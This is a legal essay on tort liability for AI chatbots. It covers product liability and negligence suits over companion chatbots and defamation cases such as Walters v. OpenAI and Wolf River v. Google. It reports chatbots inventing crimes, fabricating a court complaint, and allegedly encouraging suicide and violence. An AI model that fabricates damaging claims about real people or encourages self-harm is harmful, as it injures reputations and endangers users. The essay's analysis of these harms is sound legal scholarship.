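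Two bills in Congress address AI harms. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under a federal claim modeled on product liability. This would remove the tangibility problem, but Browning calls the bill "problematic on multiple levels". He objects that it defines some harms vaguely, that no AI companion case has yet gone to trial, and that most suits treating algorithms as products have failed. The last two are weak objections to a statute, since the failure of suits under existing law could equally be a reason to change that law.

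By contrast, President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light national regulation.

### Did Browning change his mind?

At the end of the 2026 article, Browning asks whether the lawsuits over companion chatbots could produce a new doctrine, as Traynor's opinion in the exploding bottle case eventually did. He thinks this is possible but unlikely, because the companies can settle such cases in waves and few courts accept that a chatbot is a product. He prefers a comprehensive federal law to self-regulation, a patchwork of state laws or waiting for the courts.

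His attitude to Section 230 did change. He now argues that companies should not use it to escape responsibility for their companions, because the model at least partly creates its answers. This is consistent with his earlier article, in which he defended platforms on the ground that their users created the harmful content.

The difference between platforms and chatbots also weakens Browning's earlier case against product liability. He had argued that a company cannot vouch for everything its users post, but the developer of a companion chatbot trains the model, sets its personality and decides how it responds to someone in distress. Browning does not draw this conclusion about his earlier case. He still cites his 2024 article as evidence that courts are reluctant to apply product liability, though most of the cases in it concern messages or videos from other people.

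### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Browning discusses Megan Garcia's suit but doesn't report its most relevant ruling. On May 21, 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that the Character.AI app was a product for the purposes of some of her claims. At that stage the court had to assume her allegations were true.

The court noted that Florida follows the older Restatement (Second), which gives examples of products but no definition. It accepted that ideas and words are generally not products, but followed a Florida decision that treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product when the alleged defect was in the app itself. Garcia complained that Character.AI did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content and programmed its characters with human mannerisms. The court let her product claims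 proceed to the extent that they arose from such defects rather than from ideas or expressions within the app.

That line is harder to draw here than in *Lemmon*, where the speed filter was dangerous whatever message the passenger sent, because Setzer's alleged injuries came through conversation. The court reasoned that the harmful exchanges were possible only because of the design defects, but a broad reading of that reasoning could turn almost any harmful answer into a design defect. In the drain cleaner case, the software company would respond to any complaint about a missing filter by saying that the recipe was only information.

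Browning says in a footnote that the judge rejected a motion to dismiss on Section 230 grounds, but the passage he quotes is about the First Amendment. In it, the court said it was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The companies mainly argued that the First Amendment protected them and that the app was not a product.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others on undisclosed terms. The settlement supports Browning's prediction that companies will pay to avoid precedents, since no appeals court will now review the product ruling in Garcia's case.

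Other courts remain divided. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 Missouri appeals court ruling that Lyft's app was a product and a 2023 California state court ruling that social media platforms were not, though the California court allowed negligence claims against them. Chambers' guide for lawyers, *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), takes *Garcia* as confirmation that courts are extending their focus on design from social media to chatbots. But *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that such early victories may give plaintiffs false hope.

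Plaintiffs continue to file new suits, several of them based on negligence. In October 2026 the advocacy group Tech Justice Law announced three more against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. OpenAI has also asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

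### Would negligence work better?

Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, makes the strongest case against relying on product liability. He argues that foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and AI agents, can injure people in ways product liability does not cover, because it applies only to products that someone sells or otherwise distributes commercially. Suppose a developer keeps a model for its own use and has it sell subscriptions on message boards. The model encourages a stranger's delusions about his brother, and the stranger attacks the brother. The brother could sue for negligence, but he has no product liability claim because the developer never sold or distributed the model. The same gap appears if thieves steal a poorly guarded model and use it to hurt people.

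Ramakrishnan also objects to the word "design". An automated process finds a model's billions of internal settings during training, so developers do not choose them one by one. The developer's real mistake may be testing the model too little or failing to monitor it after release. A California jury in a design case weighs the product's benefits and risks against those of an alternative design, whereas a jury in a negligence case can ask directly whether the company behaved reasonably.

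He concedes that negligence also has gaps. It rarely covers purely emotional or financial harm, and victims may struggle to prove what a developer did wrong. In the Raine case, for example, OpenAI says it tested its model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness when a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a child's suicide. The majority in *Escola* allowed a similar inference. Ramakrishnan is also open to narrow strict liability for a model's egregious behavior.

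Browning has not answered this argument, but his articles suggest a limited reply. Character.AI and OpenAI distribute their chatbots commercially, so the gap for stolen and internal models does not affect most of the victims he writes about. Many of their complaints also concern features that a company deliberately chose, such as persistent memory or a simulated personality, and "design" describes those well. But his two strongest precedents, *Lemmon* and *Maynard*, are negligence cases, and he doubts that courts will develop a product doctrine for chatbots at all.

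Like Browning, Ramakrishnan thinks lawsuits are not enough. He worries that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating the dangers of their own models, since any evidence they find could help a plaintiff. He wants the government or independent experts to have the power to make sure developers look for and reduce those dangers.

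## Who is liable when a chatbot defames someone?

Product liability and negligence mostly compensate people for physical injuries. Suppose the hardware store's chatbot had instead told customers that a local plumber once went to prison for fraud. The plumber is physically unhurt but loses work, so he would sue for defamation. He would have to show that the statement was false, reached someone else and damaged his reputation, and that the defendant was at fault. A private individual usually has to prove only negligence, but a public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court introduced the actual malice rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) to protect public debate.

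In *Libel by Chatbot?*, Browning argues that these rules can still work for chatbots if courts look at the people who built and ran the system.

### Four types of AI libel

Browning sorts the cases into four types. *AI and your business libel risks* (2024), a client note from the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, had already divided AI libel into four categories, so the scheme is not entirely his own.

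In libel by hallucination, the chatbot makes something up. ChatGPT generated a false claim that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who had reported the bribery. Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a formal notice in March 2023, but he never sued. A newer version of ChatGPT got the story right, and a lawsuit would have been expensive and required proof of how many people had seen the false claim.

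Libel by juxtaposition combines true facts about different people. Microsoft's Bing listed the Air Force service and degrees of Jeffery Battle, who calls himself the Aerospace Professor, then added, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". The man sentenced was Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had tried to join the Taliban. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft for $25 million in 2023, but in October 2024 a federal judge sent the dispute to private arbitration because he had accepted the company's terms of service.

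Browning illustrates the other two types with invented examples. Libel by misquote would occur if a chatbot quoted a prominent anti-abortion activist as supporting abortion. Libel by omission could occur if an article about the manslaughter case against the actor Alec Baldwin left out the case's dismissal.

Newspapers and other publishers made similar mistakes long before AI. During the Whitewater investigations of the 1990s, an Arkansas newspaper reported that a lawyer named Eugene Fitzhugh had been indicted, but printed a photograph of another lawyer, J. Michael Fitzhugh. In *Little Rock Newspapers v. Fitzhugh* (1997), the state supreme court upheld a verdict for the man in the photograph because the newspaper had been negligent. Browning also cites a Georgia case about a transmission repair shop whose slogan, "Get it in gear", appeared in the Yellow Pages as "Get it in rear".

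He uses these cases to answer the objection that a chatbot's output has no human speaker. In his view, human error is enough for liability, whether someone made it while composing the text or creating the technology that produced it. But the newspaper's mistake was easy to identify, because someone had picked the wrong photograph. The plumber would have to find a careless decision in how the model was trained, tested or run.

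### Why Section 230 should not protect the output

An AI company could avoid these questions if Section 230 protected it. Browning accepts that Google may be immune when it displays a link to an article falsely accusing someone of murder, because somebody else wrote the article. But a chatbot assembles words into new sentences, and Browning argues that when it produces an accusation its sources do not contain, the company has helped create the content. He relies on decisions such as *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), under which a defendant loses immunity if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful.

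The law professor Eugene Volokh reached the same conclusion about newly composed falsehoods in *Large Libel Models?* (2023), which Browning cites on other points. *Beyond the Search Bar* (Business Law Today, 2024) also warned that AI search engines may face more liability than older online services.

The argument is strongest for hallucinations. It is weaker when a chatbot accurately repeats a libel from a website, because someone else made the accusation. Battle's case falls in between, because other people had supplied the facts about both men, but Bing joined those facts with the word "However" as if they described one man.

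In the main American cases, courts have not settled whether Section 230 applies to defamation by chatbots. OpenAI won the Walters case, discussed below, on other grounds. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) rejected three arguments against a Delaware suit, none of them based on Section 230.

In one passage Browning claims more than his argument supports. He writes that when Google's AI arranges words into damaging falsehoods that aren't in its sources, "it is liable". But losing Section 230 protection only removes a defense. Like a newspaper, Google could still win if the plaintiff failed to prove fault or another element of defamation.

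### Whose knowledge counts?

Some scholars doubt that a plaintiff can prove malice or negligence when the words came from an algorithm. Grimmelmann, in *The Defamation Machine*, asks whether an AI system can mean or know anything, though he points out that the law has always been willing to use legal fictions for artificial persons such as corporations. Browning avoids the philosophical problem by asking what the company's developers and decision makers knew. Tenzer, in *Defamation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly thinks that plaintiffs can still win because humans and companies create and curate these systems.

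Browning's comparison of an AI company to a news organization works fairly well for negligence. A court can ask whether a newspaper had sensible editing procedures, and it can ask similar questions about a developer's training data and safeguards.

The comparison does not hold for actual malice. A reporter who invents a crime knows that it is invented, but nobody at an AI company reads the chatbot's answer before the user does, and the developers may never have heard of the person it describes. They know that their model sometimes produces falsehoods, just as a newspaper publisher knows that some of next year's articles will contain mistakes, but that general knowledge does not show that anyone knew a particular statement was false.

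### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, tried to base a case on such general knowledge. In May 2023 Fred Riehl, who edits a gun news website, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. According to ChatGPT's summary, the suit accused Walters of embezzling from the foundation while serving as its treasurer. Walters had never held that position, and the real lawsuit did not mention him. When Riehl asked for the full complaint, ChatGPT generated a fake one with the wrong case number.

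Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board and knew that ChatGPT made things up, established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog.

On May 19, 2025, a Georgia court granted OpenAI summary judgment, ruling for the company without a trial. The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given OpenAI's repeated warnings and Riehl's experience with the software. Walters also admitted he had suffered no damages. He had never asked OpenAI for a correction, so he could not get punitive damages either.

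Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all when it knew the model would hallucinate. The judge replied that this would make a developer liable for every mistaken output, however much care it took. She considered that strict liability, "not a negligence standard." Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. The judge also held that he was a public figure and that he had not shown actual malice, because OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce hallucinations.

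Browning thinks the decision settles little. In his view, the lack of damages was enough to defeat the claim, and much of the rest depended on the particular parties, the judge and Georgia law. He also doubts that Riehl's disbelief should have mattered so much, since a reasonable reader without Riehl's background might have believed the summary. Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, agrees that the claim failed on fairly conventional grounds and left important questions open.

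The negligence ruling is harder to dismiss as a product of unusual facts, because any plaintiff who can prove only that a model sometimes hallucinates will face the same objection. A commentary from the think tank AEI (2025) defends the outcome as good policy because it rewards companies for warning users and reducing errors. According to Goldman's blog, a drawback of judging OpenAI by industry practice is that OpenAI, as the leading company, largely sets that practice. It will therefore probably always meet the standard, while smaller developers may not.

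### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has much of the evidence that Walters lacked. In September 2024, its employees discovered that Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, falsely described the company as facing a lawsuit from the state's attorney general for deceptive sales practices. The overview cited four sources, but according to the complaint, none of them reported that anyone had sued Wolf River. One was the attorney general's announcement of a case against other solar businesses. Google's autocomplete also suggested searches such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit".

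Wolf River can cite readers who apparently believed the statement and acted on it. Browning lists four lost contracts from the complaint, worth $39,680, $26,400, $150,000 and $147,400, for a total of $363,480. The customer with the largest contract canceled even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that the story was false, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026).

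The amount of the loss will still be disputed. In March 2025 Wolf River's lawyers claimed $24.7 million in damages for 2024 alone, and by June their estimate had risen to between $110 million and $210 million. The four contracts add up to less than 2 percent of the $24.7 million, and the lost profit on them would be smaller still. Wolf River would need evidence that many other customers left, or never called, because of Google.

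Fault is the most uncertain element. Browning expects the court to treat Wolf River as a private figure, so it should not have to show actual malice to recover its proven losses. But after Walters, it would be unwise to argue only that Google knew its AI made mistakes. A better argument is that Google could have checked whether the four pages supported the accusation before displaying them as sources. Volokh's 2023 article similarly suggests claiming that the company negligently left out a practical safeguard, such as checking that quotations are real. The plaintiff would then be criticizing a specific decision, which answers the Georgia judge's concern about strict liability.

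The Volokh Conspiracy also considers Wolf River's case considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company appears to be a private figure with tangible losses. Google moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota state court on January 9, 2026, because Google had missed the deadline for moving it. The judge did not rule on whether Google had defamed anyone.

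### Do disclaimers help?

Google's warning to Wolf River's customers was much weaker than the ones Riehl saw. Readers saw it only after clicking "show more", and it described generative AI as "experimental" and recommended consulting a professional for legal advice. A homeowner choosing a solar installer could easily miss it, or reasonably think it had nothing to do with the company's reputation.

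Browning argues that even a clear warning should not excuse an AI company. Readers know that newspapers make mistakes, yet newspapers can still be liable for libel. He adds that AI companies emphasize their chatbots' unreliability when it suits them, but boast about the chatbots' bar exam scores. In a brief reported in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, Walters similarly compared OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who admits a story might not be true and then tells it anyway.

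The newspaper comparison is a little too simple. Readers are vaguely aware that journalists err, but a notice beside an answer explicitly tells them to verify it, which could reasonably affect how much they believe. The notice should not decide every case, though, because the person whose reputation is at stake never agreed to it and a busy customer may not check. If a general disclaimer were always enough to defeat a claim, Wolf River would lose even though its customers believed the overview and canceled.

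In January 2026, Google was still arguing to a federal judge in Illinois that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking AI Overviews as fact, as Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026). In the Delaware case, Adams refused to consider Google's disclaimers before the parties had gathered evidence of what users saw.

### Telling the company about the falsehood

Browning's best answer to the problem of knowledge is to notify the company. He argues that if the company learns its chatbot is generating a specific libel and does nothing, it is acting with reckless disregard for the truth. Volokh made much the same argument in 2023, when he proposed a notice-and-blocking system in which companies would filter out a particular falsehood after learning about it.

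The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has tested this idea twice. Meta's chatbot had falsely linked him to the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. Starbuck notified Meta on August 5, 2024, the day he found out, and sued in April 2025, alleging that the falsehoods had continued. A Meta executive then apologized and acknowledged that the company's fix had not solved the underlying problem. Browning describes the case as pending, but Meta settled in August 2025 and hired Starbuck to advise it on political bias in its chatbot, according to a news story carried by techyes.

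Starbuck's suit against Google has produced the most useful ruling so far. He sued over 22 outputs from August to October 2025, including false claims of sexual assault and a criminal record. He alleges that he wrote to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, before any of the outputs appeared. On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that these letters might help prove actual malice. She distinguished Walters partly because the plaintiff in that case had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false.

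The ruling supports Browning's argument, but it came at an early stage of the case. In Delaware, a claim survives a motion to dismiss if success is possible, even if it is not probable. Adams had not seen the letters and assumed that they might have identified the same falsehoods. Under this standard, she also provisionally accepted the chatbot's "admission" that Google had deliberately biased it against Starbuck. To win, Starbuck must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the individuals responsible for the output acted with actual malice, and a letter to the legal department may not be enough to prove that.

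Liability is harder to judge when the company responds but the falsehood returns. Battle reported that Bing's false results disappeared after his complaints and then resurfaced elsewhere, and Meta's first fix also failed. Browning's rule covers a company that "took no action", which describes neither company. A company that made an honest but poor attempt at a fix may have been careless, but is harder to call reckless. A court could reasonably expect more after a second or third complaint, particularly if the company had an effective alternative. When Browning repeated the Wolf River searches, he could not get an AI Overview, and he infers that Google had turned the feature off for them. If so, Google could stop the harm without retraining its model.

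James Keene's suit against Google may test how courts treat repeated complaints. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that in September a federal judge in Illinois let part of the suit proceed. Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that AI Overviews falsely described him as serving a life sentence, and that the false statements continued long after he told Google about them.

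A German court held Google liable in 2026 for false claims about two Munich publishing companies in its AI Overviews. Google had not corrected the claims after receiving a cease-and-desist letter, according to ASIS International (2026). Google said it would appeal (Foo, 2026). The decision does not bind American courts, and Browning stresses that European law differs. For example, the EU's data protection rules let people demand the correction of false personal data.

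Notice also comes too late for some victims. The chatbot's answers appear in private conversations, so the plumber may lose work before he learns what it has been telling customers. He would have to prove negligence to recover those losses, and a public figure might recover nothing.

### Free speech

The First Amendment limits how far courts can adapt libel law to help someone defamed by a chatbot. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court let states choose the standard of fault for private plaintiffs suing publishers and broadcasters, as long as they did not impose liability without fault. Browning mentions product liability suits as a sign that the law is already adapting to chatbots. But strict liability for defamatory output would conflict with *Gertz*, at least if courts give AI companies the same protection as the press.

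Character.AI claimed broader protection in the Garcia case, arguing that tort liability would restrict the public's right to receive speech, according to a filing quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). That argument is weaker in defamation cases because courts have long allowed damages for false statements of fact when the plaintiff proves the required fault. Browning notes that Justices Thomas and Gorsuch want the Supreme Court to reconsider *Sullivan*, but his argument about notice would work under the existing rule.

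It could still suppress some true statements. Suppose a politician who took bribes complains that a chatbot is defaming him by saying so. The company would not be liable for leaving the accurate answer in place, but blocking every answer about him may be cheaper than investigating the complaint. An AI company may also have less reason to defend any single answer than a newspaper has to defend a story it researched. Browning does not discuss this risk. Courts could reduce it by requiring a complaint to identify the false statement and include some evidence against it. Wolf River could have done this by pointing to the four pages Google cited.
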